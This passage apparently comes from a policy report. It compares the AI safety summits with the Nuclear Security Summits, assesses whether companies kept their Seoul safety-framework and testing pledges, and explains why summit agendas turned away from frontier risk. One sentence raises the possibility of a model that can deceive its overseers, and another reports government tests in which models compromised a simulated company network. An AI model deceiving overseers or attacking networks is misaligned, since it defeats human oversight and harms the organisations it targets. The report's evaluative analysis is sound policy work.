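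The summits also helped bring a treaty amendment into force. The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material set protection requirements for civil material in international transport. A 2005 amendment extended them to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage, but it could not take effect until enough countries had ratified it. Only 18 of the 53 summit countries had done so before the first summit. The amendment reached the required total just before the 2016 summit, and by mid-2018, 48 of the summit countries had ratified it.

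Another 52 countries that didn't take part in the summits ratified it over the same period, so the summits can't explain the whole increase. But about six in seven of the summit countries that hadn't yet ratified it did so, compared with roughly two in five of the other UN members. Some of that gap must be due to which countries were invited, since countries with nuclear material have more reason to join.

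The other figures need similar care. The 1,500 kilograms are a tiny part of the thousands of tonnes that states have produced, but a crude bomb takes only tens of kilograms, and a thief would look for the worst-guarded store. Governments had wanted many of these removals for years, and the summits sped them up. By the Seoul summit, governments had kept more than 90% of their house gifts from 2010, but they had chosen these promises themselves. Kutchesfahani and colleagues count more than 935 commitments over the four summits, an average of 18 per country. A single commitment can be a workshop or the removal of a country's last bomb-grade uranium.

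### Limits, and what survived

Most of the world's nuclear material is in military hands, and the summits did little about it. Kees Nederlof, a former Dutch sherpa, points out in the 2018 review that even the amended convention doesn't cover military material and has no means of verification. Negotiators argued at summit after summit about whether to include this material.

Russia attended the first three summits but declined to come in 2016. By then it had ended its cooperation with the United States on nuclear security, after relations collapsed over Ukraine in 2014. CSIS partly blames the design of the summits, which were so closely tied to Obama that Russia's quarrel with Washington extended to the whole project. Russia stayed in the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which it co-chaired with the United States.

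The final communiqué, in the copy published by govinfo (2016), announced the end of the process "in this format". Participants agreed voluntary action plans for five bodies that would carry on the work:

- the UN;
- the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA);
- Interpol;
- the Global Initiative;
- the Global Partnership, which funds work to secure dangerous materials.

Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns*, thought the plans added little to what these bodies were already doing.

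The Americans had hoped that ministers would bring similar gifts to the IAEA's own conferences, but this largely did not happen at the first one after the summits, in December 2016. CSIS attributes the weak result to countries that resented being left out of the summits and refused to build on their conclusions. Holgate, by then the American ambassador to the IAEA, recalls instead that the countries repeating their old arguments about money, military material and disarmament were essentially those that had been most active at the summits. If she is right, inviting more countries to the summits would not have helped much.

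By 2018 Holgate thought that momentum had slowed and that officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' promises. Work that had been finished or written into law, such as the removals and the treaty amendment, lasted best. A contact group of former sherpas and about two dozen training centres also survived, but there was no longer pressure to bring something new every two years.

### How far the analogy holds

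Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology have mostly looked at the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. CIRSD, a Belgrade research centre, lists Sam Altman and the AI researcher Gary Marcus among those who wanted an IAEA for AI, and several nuclear specialists among those who advised against copying nuclear governance too closely. Velasco and colleagues looked for models for running the AI summits in the G7, the G20 and the UN climate conferences. The Nuclear Security Summits are in some ways a closer match, because they were also a temporary series that relied on voluntary commitments.

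#### A material that inspectors can count

Inspectors can weigh uranium and watch it leave the country, but a trained AI model is a file, and nobody can be sure that every copy has been deleted. Belfield suggests controlling AI chips instead, since training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of them. By his figures, fewer than one in 400,000 chips is among the most advanced AI chips, and many steps in making them depend on a single company. They also become outdated quickly, which makes them hard to stockpile.

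This is a good argument for keeping track of chips, but chips are not equivalent to bomb-grade uranium. Many countries could give up the uranium because a safer fuel would run the same reactors. Advanced chips have no harmless substitute, and developing countries went to New Delhi asking for more computing power, so countries would not want to promise to become "chip-free".

#### A sponsor in the White House

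Obama gave governments a strong reason to bring commitments to the Nuclear Security Summits. CSIS describes countries with little previous interest in nuclear security lining up for a photograph with him. The AI summits have no comparable patron. This makes them less vulnerable to one country's disputes, and they continued after the United States refused to endorse the Paris statement. But no leader has the same interest in asking every government at each summit what it has done since the last one.

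The current American administration is an unlikely sponsor, but it might still accept voluntary pledges. Cann and colleagues trace their use to scepticism in Washington about treaties, and a house gift leaves each government free to decide what it will do.

#### Treaties and an agency to take over

The nuclear summits could hand their work to an agency that already wrote security guidance and advised governments, but the AI summits have no obvious successor. The UN's Global Dialogue drew on the first report of a new scientific panel, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. But the AI safety institutes, which test frontier models, have their own network, which did not include China when Velasco and colleagues listed its members.

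Belfield thinks an agency could grow out of the institutes and the summits. Once they had agreed on common safeguards, the agency would check compliance and perhaps inspect data centres. He expects its members to be mainly American allies, without China. Such a group of advanced countries could deepen global inequality. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that people have made the same complaint about the nuclear regime. Building the agency would also take time. The IAEA agreed its model rules for inspections only in the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding.

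#### A planned end

In 2010 the leaders set themselves four years to secure all vulnerable nuclear material, and in 2014 governments declared success for civil programmes. Limiting the number of meetings helped them focus. The AI summits have no such task to complete, because developers keep releasing new models with new risks. A deadline for a particular piece of work, such as testing models for a given danger before the next summit, would still be useful. Planning to end the series would be riskier than it was for nuclear security, where progress slowed even though an agency was ready to take over.

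#### Private firms

At the nuclear summits, governments made promises they could usually carry out themselves or order the operators of licensed sites to carry out. The nuclear industry held its own summits alongside them. Most frontier AI models belong to private companies, which in many countries need no licence to build them. A government therefore needs a law or the company's consent before it can promise that a dangerous model will stay off the market.

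The AI summits dealt with this by getting promises directly from companies, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) calls the summits a key source of such commitments. The text that sixteen companies agreed to at Seoul was in effect a gift basket. But a company that keeps its promises may lose customers to competitors, a risk Ukraine did not face when it gave up its uranium.

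### What could carry over

House gifts would work for AI if governments promised things within their own power. Britain, for example, could promise to give its institute a legal right to test models before release, and name the date by which Parliament would vote on it. Countries without frontier developers could contribute too. Gabon had no bomb-grade uranium to remove, but during the years of the nuclear summits it set up a nuclear safety agency and trained customs officers. For AI, such a country might set up a national system for reporting incidents, or test whether safeguards work in local languages.

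Progress reports would be even easier to copy. Governments at first resisted reporting because they associated nuclear security with secrecy, yet more than 90% of them submitted reports in 2012 and 2014. The reports left out sensitive details but still showed outsiders which laws had changed. AI institutes could publish how many models they had tested and for which dangers, without explaining how to get round a safeguard. A common form would make their reports better than the nuclear ones. The UN climate conference of 2015, which also used national pledges, added a detailed system for monitoring them.

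Gift baskets suit the larger AI summits particularly well. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that the growing number of participants and aims has crowded the agenda. CSIS found that the most substantive promises at the nuclear summits were in the gift baskets rather than the communiqués, and thought that more participants would have done these promises little harm. The AI series already has similar arrangements, such as the Trusted AI Commons, but no regular practice of reporting on each one at the next summit and making a further promise.

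A gift basket can also gain members after its summit ends. In 2014, 35 countries promised to follow the IAEA's security guidance in their national rules and to accept reviews by outside experts. The IAEA then published the text as a circular, and any country could join the commitment. China and India joined in 2016, but countries that had never attended the summits had still not joined by about 2018.

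The Seoul pledge on severe-risk thresholds might have worked better in this form. Britain, South Korea and a few others could have published a provisional threshold before the Paris summit and invited the rest to join, instead of waiting for everyone to agree. Without the United States and China, the threshold would not have covered most leading developers, but it would at least have given companies the outside standard they lacked.

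## Whether the pledges were kept

The AI summits have no equivalent of the nuclear summits' progress reports, so outsiders have had to work out what companies and governments did after each meeting. How much they can find out depends on the kind of pledge.

### What an outsider can check

| Kind of promise | Example from Seoul | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | A safety framework before the Paris summit | The document and its date |
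| Do something inside the company | Assess a model's risks before release | Test records, an inspection or a named outside tester |
| Achieve a result | Keep severe risks below the threshold | A measurable threshold, test results and proof that the safeguards work |

A company can keep a promise to publish a framework even if its models exceed the framework's risk thresholds. xAI, for example, published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in cyber tests, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A month later, xAI published the final framework without the thresholds.

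xAI published a framework, but it is much harder to judge whether the company kept the risk low enough. The thresholds were only in a draft, and the Seoul text allows a company to release a model that crosses a threshold if its safeguards are good enough. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe their safety tests, so outsiders had little evidence to assess.

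*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, which they had made from 2023. The researchers turned eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

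A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise. A company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it, so a low score on an internal promise shows only that outsiders cannot verify whether the company kept it. The researchers suggest that companies report what they have done about each promise, for instance six months after making it.

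### How many companies published a framework

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the testing organisation METR, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had published only a summary of its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework limited to AI that runs on its devices.

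The companies had promised to publish these documents before the Paris summit of February 2025. At most eleven of the twenty met that deadline with a finished framework, since xAI did not release its final version until August. By December 2025, ten of the original sixteen companies had published, as had two of the four that joined late, Magic and NVIDIA, so the late joiners do not explain the low total.

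The total does not seem to have risen much since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework. The best evidence on the other four companies without one is still METR's count from late 2025.

Mistral may have an unpublished framework. It signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies supply a framework to the European Commission's AI Office. Doing so would meet the regulator's needs, but it would not fulfil Mistral's promise at Seoul to publish one.

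### What the frameworks contain

The Seoul text asks that a framework include, among other things, thresholds and a commitment to stop if safeguards fail. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares what the twelve frameworks cover. The scores beside them come from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
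|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
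| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the twenty companies had published a framework with all three elements. This test is slightly strict, because the Seoul text allows thresholds that do not depend on capabilities, but the figure of twelve out of twenty still overstates compliance.

SaferAI's scores are low partly because its standard is high. The researchers took 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". The median framework scored 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so most companies could improve considerably without developing new methods.

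Some of the gaps are serious. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and words such as "severe" often had no measurable meaning. Almost no company had a process for finding kinds of danger not yet listed. Seven of the twelve did not mention internal auditors, who would check that the company followed its own rules.

The scores measure what a company has written down, not how well it behaves or whether its thresholds are set appropriately, so a careful company that says little will score badly. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third, though the researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

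For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, but the experts decide the grades. On safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C−, xAI a D and Mistral an F. Z.ai had no framework but got a D−, partly because it had signed safety commitments and had a dedicated safety team. The index broadly agrees with SaferAI about the leaders, but it uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for this area, so the agreement is not very strong confirmation.

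### The promise to stop

The promise to stop was the most demanding that companies made at Seoul. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its framework the commitment to pause development when its safety measures were inadequate. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that the company cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that a developer who stops alone may only let less careful rivals take the lead.

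According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. With Anthropic, that makes four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained all three elements.

The experts' grades do not fully reflect this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, had given Anthropic only a C+ for its framework. The grade then rose, although one reviewer thought the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The new framework was more detailed and provided for outside reviews, so a reader could reasonably think it a better document despite its weaker promise.

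Anthropic's argument is somewhat persuasive, but it is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. The companies had made the same promise at the same time, which is one way to solve a collective action problem, and the text contains no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. However, eight of the twenty companies had not published a proper framework, so Anthropic could reasonably doubt that the others would stop.

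A company breaks the promise only by going ahead with a model that is too risky. Weakening its framework does not quite do that, and the Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach. But outsiders were relying on the framework to notice when a company went ahead with such a model. They also have to know which version was in force at the time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them numbered 3.0 or higher.

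### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a company broke its Seoul commitments concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying the model beat rivals by "meaningful margins", but published no account of its safety tests at the time. A Google product manager said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow. But TIME reported that Google had already made the model available to all its hundreds of millions of free users.

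Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a short section on safety. A fuller version on 28 April mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* adds that Google had not answered when Fortune asked whether the British AI Security Institute was involved.

On 29 August PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians. They included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital-rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. The letter accused Google of a "failure to honour" its commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, lists what the signatories wanted:

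- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish safety reports on a fixed timetable.
- For each release it should name the outside testers, including government bodies, and say when they did their work.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that the British institute and other outsiders had tested the model. It then told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers.

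PauseAI's background paper accuses Google of breaking the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment. Google says it ran its own tests before the release, but nobody outside the company can check how thorough they were. The paper also accuses Google of not explaining whether governments had taken part in testing. This charge is easier to judge, because Google had promised to be open about this and gave no clear answer for five months, even when a journalist asked.

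The Seoul text sets no deadline for that explanation, so Google can argue that it was late rather than in breach. Its "experimental" label is a much weaker defence, because the promises would be worth very little if a company could avoid them by relabelling a product that millions use.

OpenAI also launched a tool, Deep Research, without a safety report in February 2025, and published the report 22 days later. It declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the campaign chose Google partly because DeepMind is based in London.

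### What became of testing before release

The UK Government reported that Rishi Sunak called the Bletchley agreement on testing models before and after release "historic". The published statement was worded too weakly for any company to have clearly broken it, but it is easier to check whether the testing Sunak described took place.

At first, little of the promised testing before release seems to have happened. In the spring of 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the British institute access to a model before its release. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 without giving the institute early access, and OpenAI and Meta had not shared their next models. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called testing before deployment a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, objected to companies having to go through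 the same process in every country. Politico relied partly on unnamed sources, and companies rarely discuss unreleased products, so its report may have missed some tests.

Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results. This was close to what Sunak had described, though it came a year after Bletchley and depended on the companies' consent.

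Sharing models before release did not become a rule. Google gave the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, a few months after those joint tests. Hersey noted in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (September 2025) that no rulebook obliged developers to share their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the testing bodies.

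The timing of a test matters even when a company shares its model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". That still counts as testing before release, but a model that can deceive its overseers or help someone attack a network may be dangerous inside the company too. The experts also noted that developers had offered to pay outside testers, which limits the testers' independence.

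### The scientific report

Governments kept their promise to support a report on the state of the science. An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Around 100 independent experts write it under Yoshua Bengio, with advice from a panel nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations. Aaron Bell, the MP, had reason to worry that such a report would soon be out of date, and its writers published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025.

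The promise was unusually easy to keep because it called for one document, one government provided the staff, and a named person was responsible for the result. It did not require any company to delay a product or any government to change a policy.

The United States reportedly declined to back the second edition, although it had supported the earlier work. The report was still published, as promised, but it has not brought governments to a shared understanding of the risks, which was Bletchley's first objective. A report does less to achieve that without the backing of the country where most leading developers are based.

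### Did the pledges change what companies did?

A company can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before the Seoul summit, though Google DeepMind's preceded it by only a few days. The summit therefore cannot explain why they first adopted them, but the British government's request for safety policies before Bletchley may have encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do so.

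The other nine frameworks came after Seoul, and their timing suggests that the pledge made a difference. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. They might eventually have written frameworks without the pledge, since their competitors had, but probably not all at the same time.

The Seoul summit probably led more companies to publish a framework, and may have given legislators a model to copy, but it probably contributed much less to the later improvements. By the summer of 2025 companies were preparing for legal duties in Europe, and California followed in the autumn. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to these approaching deadlines.

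### How parts of the pledges became law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that may pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the law is rather vague about how to do this, so the code of practice of July 2025 supplies the details. Under the code, companies define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. They also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

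Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is closer to the Seoul text. A large frontier developer must publish a framework and "comply with" it, and faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical but takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat offenders.

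These laws legally require companies to keep two of the easier promises, to publish a framework and to follow it. They do much less to set the limits. Under the state laws, a company still chooses its own thresholds and has to stop only if its framework requires it. Lawyers do not yet know exactly what would count as a violation, and California's maximum fine is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

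Making a framework enforceable may also tempt a company to promise less in it. A company faces no legal penalty for breaking a definite but voluntary commitment to pause, but it risks a fine once the state can enforce that commitment. Several companies weakened such commitments while these laws were passing or taking effect. Anthropic gave a different reason, and nobody has shown that the laws were the cause, but legislators who want firm commitments would be safer writing them into the law.

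In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interprets the Future of Life Institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. That is fair for the promise to stop, but California's law, which had been in force for six months, already provided an alternative to the promise to publish a framework.

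### Who is checking the New Delhi promises

No organisation seems to be tracking the pledges the thirteen companies made in New Delhi. The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 has indicators for the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the G7's reporting scheme, but none for New Delhi. METR's lists cover only safety frameworks.

The promise to publish data on how people use AI would be the easier of the two to track, though anyone tracking it would have to account for what companies such as Anthropic were already publishing. The promise to strengthen testing in more languages is harder to track because a company could add one test in Hindi and claim to have kept the promise. To dispute this, an outsider would need to know which languages the company had tested before, how well its safeguards worked in each, and whether they had improved.

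## Why the agenda moved away from frontier safety

The first summit was entirely about frontier risk, but the New Delhi promises that nobody is tracking have little to do with it. The change has at least six explanations, most of them partly right. Donald Trump's return to office is the most obvious, but the change had already begun by then.

### How far the agenda moved

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
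|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theme in the title | Safety | None | Action | Impact |
| Place of safety on the agenda | All of it | One of three goals | Part of one of five tracks | One of seven working groups |
| People attending | About 150 | No agreed figure | More than 1,000 | 300,000 to 600,000 |
| Approximate length of main text, in words | 1,130 | 680 | 750 | 850 |
| "Safety" or "safe" | 15 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
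| "Risk" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "Frontier" | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Innovation" or "innovative" | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The word counts leave out titles and lists of endorsers. The Seoul column uses the leaders' declaration.

Singh and colleagues count 15, 14, 6 and 0 references to AI safety. A recount that includes "safe" as well as "safety" matches three of those figures but gives 12 for Seoul. Reaching 14 seems to require also counting the "safe" in the title and the word "safeguards".

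The totals are also misleading because the texts differ in length. "Safe" and "safety" appear about 13 times per thousand words in the Bletchley text and 18 times in the Seoul text, but the higher rate doesn't show that Seoul put more emphasis on safety. Of the 12 uses in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), four are in the names of other things, such as the Bletchley summit and a UN resolution, and five are in a formula that puts safety beside innovation and inclusivity. The other three concern trustworthy design, safety institutes and safety research.

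The word "risk" is a better guide. Its uses fell from 18 at the first summit to four at the second, although the two were only six months apart, Britain was a host of both, and Joe Biden was still president. Part of the fall is due to the choice of text, because the pledge on severe risks was in the ministers' statement the next day, which this count excludes. Even so, the leaders had clearly begun to talk about AI differently.

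eTrade for all dates the change later. It has "safety" and "risk" dominating the language of both early summits, and "innovation" coming to the fore in Paris. The counts support this for Bletchley but not for Seoul, where innovation came up more often than it did in Paris.

The word counts show what negotiators wanted to emphasise or avoid. A count of zero is hard to attribute to chance in a text that drew on a working group called "Safe and Trusted AI". But the counts can't show what governments mean by a word. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps how terms are connected in American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025, and finds that all three use the language of safety and risk within very different systems of ideas. Governments can also repeat a word without promising anything, or do safety work under another name, as with the AI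 Safety Commons that became the Trusted AI Commons.

### Six explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right |
|---|---|
| Each host pursued its own interest | The agenda changes with the host, well before the summit opens |
| The American government changed | Little changes before January 2025, and a lot afterwards |
| More members meant a thinner text | Smaller groups agree on stronger texts |
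| Fear of catastrophe faded while competition grew | Governments lose interest in severe risks everywhere, and talk more about investment |
| Safety work moved to institutes, companies and law | Governments do more elsewhere as they say less at summits |
| The first agenda was too narrow | Later hosts add subjects but keep the original one |

More than one of these can be true.

### What the dates rule out

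The American explanation doesn't fit the timing. In the Seoul Declaration of 21 May 2024, leaders had already made innovation and inclusivity goals alongside safety. The declaration also called the summit in France the "AI Action Summit", so the French had dropped "safety" from the title more than five months before the American election. The governance group led by Singh and Verdier began meeting around July 2024, seven months before the Paris summit. The Council of the European Union circulated the statement on 7 February 2025, four days before JD Vance spoke.

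Alanoca and Okolo write that the turbulence of Trump's first hundred days defined the Paris summit. It may have defined the mood in the hall, but it cannot have defined the programme. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, gives a more careful account, treating Vance's speech as the epitome of the shift and noting that Seoul had "subtly foreshadowed" it by adding innovation to the agenda.

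The new US administration had more influence on what came later. It refused to endorse the Paris statement, and India then left most of what Washington had objected to out of its own statement. India had good reason to do so, because it wanted the United States to endorse the text.

### Why every host moved in the same direction

The host explanation fits the timing much better. It also fits Britain, whose government had only recently chosen to focus on safety. Ritchie and colleagues describe a July 2022 policy paper in which the British government asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". A summit based on that paper would have looked more like Paris than Bletchley. Then ChatGPT came out, and Rishi Sunak saw a role for Britain in frontier AI safety.

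France and India had other goals for their summits. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, is one of the few people to have attended all four summits. In Singh and Cuéllar (2026), *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, he recalls that the French wanted to change Europe's image as mainly a regulator and bring Europe closer to the frontier. India used its summit to show off government-backed models trained on Indian data and hosted on an Indian cloud, as Chatham House explains, and to present itself as an alternative to the United States and China.

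None of the three later hosts returned to frontier safety, although one might have been expected to if hosts simply followed their own interests and the agenda varied accordingly. Part of the reason may be that Britain had already claimed the subject, so a later host that wanted to stand out needed a different one. A lack of expertise in advanced AI probably mattered too, as Velasco and colleagues had feared.

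Growing competition explains the common direction better. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that by 2026 governments were mainly competing for AI's economic benefits and worrying much less about its dangers. OpenAI announced its $500 billion Stargate project in early 2025, and the Bank of China proposed $137 billion for AI infrastructure, according to RUSI. These announcements came after France had settled its agenda, so they reinforced the change but did not start it.

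Britain, which had founded the series, also shifted its emphasis towards AI's opportunities. Its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, introduced an AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025 and wrote that Britain should provide global leadership in seizing those opportunities "as we have done on AI safety". Britain was competing for the same investment as other countries. It was not hosting a summit at the time, so a host's wish for a successful one cannot explain the shift.

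The other half of this explanation, that fear of catastrophe faded, is weaker. The hosts gave that fear less room, and the French organisers certainly discouraged it. RUSI reports that banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". But the International AI Safety Report expressed no less concern than before, and many of the people at the side events in Paris and New Delhi were no less worried.

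### More countries, less text

The idea that more signatories produce weaker texts fits the Paris and New Delhi summits better than Seoul. Only ten countries and the EU took part in the Seoul leaders' session, yet they wrote far less about risk than the 28 countries at Bletchley had. Excluding organisations, 58 countries endorsed the Paris statement and at least 87 endorsed the New Delhi declaration, while the passages on safety shrank and then vanished.

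"Safety" and "risk" were already missing from the New Delhi draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February 2026, so the eventual signatories could not have removed them during the summit. More likely, the hosts wanted many signatories and wrote a text that almost any government could accept. CEPA similarly calls the breadth "by design" and the bar low. If so, the size of the group was the hosts' goal, and the explanation again depends on their interests.

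### A correction that also removed things

Bletchley's agenda was narrow, and many governments had good reasons to want more on jobs, languages and access. The later summits could have added these subjects while keeping frontier safety, which is roughly what happened at Seoul. The Paris summit added many subjects but only alluded to frontier safety, and the New Delhi declaration left it out.

There was a way to widen the agenda without losing its core. Velasco and colleagues set out three possible scopes for the series:

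- the governance of advanced AI alone, which they thought could seem too focused on potential negatives;
- the governance of advanced AI together with its opportunities, such as faster scientific discovery, for which they saw a precedent in Seoul;
- the governance of advanced AI together with general AI questions, which was the French approach.

They worried that the third would draw the summits into wider disputes, such as those over social media regulation, and make agreement harder. The second would have addressed much of the criticism of Bletchley.

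eTrade for all makes the boldest case that Paris was a correction, "not a step back but a leap forward" from speculative dangers to immediate ones. It points out that the French deliberately lowered their ambition, even calling the text a "statement" instead of a "declaration". But its own reading of the diplomatic language counts against it. To have "noted" the companies' safety commitments, it explains, falls just short of ignoring them. A host that only wanted to add subjects would have had no need to treat the old one so coolly.

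### New names for the safety institutes

The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. That June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both changes are useful evidence of what the two governments wanted, although they came too late to have caused the shift in Paris.

The American name change reflects the new administration. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as freeing innovators from censorship and regulation, and gave the centre the job of resisting burdensome foreign rules. The administration changed the name again in October 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

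Britain had renamed its institute four months before the Americans renamed theirs. The same British government said it had rejected the Paris statement partly because the statement neglected national security. RUSI took that refusal, and Britain's continued spending on its institute, as possible signs that Britain would defend the Bletchley legacy. A less generous reading is that Britain changed the name to avoid words Washington disliked. Both readings may be true, since changing a name is an easy way to please an ally.

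Governments kept testing models for cyber and biological dangers, which suggests they had not simply stopped worrying about severe risks. If they had, they would probably have closed these institutes or given them something else to do. Cuéllar had feared that the Trump administration would dismantle the American institute, but in April 2026 he still considered it a first-rate source of knowledge on how to test frontier models. The institutes did narrow their scope, moving towards the misuse that had worried the British at Bletchley and away from harms that critics had accused that summit of neglecting. Singh and colleagues instead describe the change as a broadening from earlier concerns about bias and freedom of speech.

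The renaming therefore supports the explanation that safety work moved elsewhere, at least where it concerned national security. It also shows that some governments, though not all, had come to find the word "safety" awkward. The international network of institutes dropped the word from its name in December 2025, but a month earlier Australia had announced the Australian AI Safety Institute.

Law had taken over less of the work. In early 2026 Asia Society counted only two binding AI regulations in effect worldwide, one of them South Korea's AI Basic Act. The count evidently left out American state laws such as California's, but most countries were still consulting or relying on voluntary rules. Testing and company frameworks had largely moved elsewhere, but no institute or legislature took up the task ministers had set themselves in Seoul, which was to agree internationally on how much risk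 is too much.

### The White House accord

The danger that the summits had stopped discussing grew during 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December, the British AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders. But no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

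By then the American government had made its own arrangement with the industry. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred term for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. (Reports in December name SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, instead of xAI.)

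The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These commitments are voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. On 3 December the companies and the chairs of Trump's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

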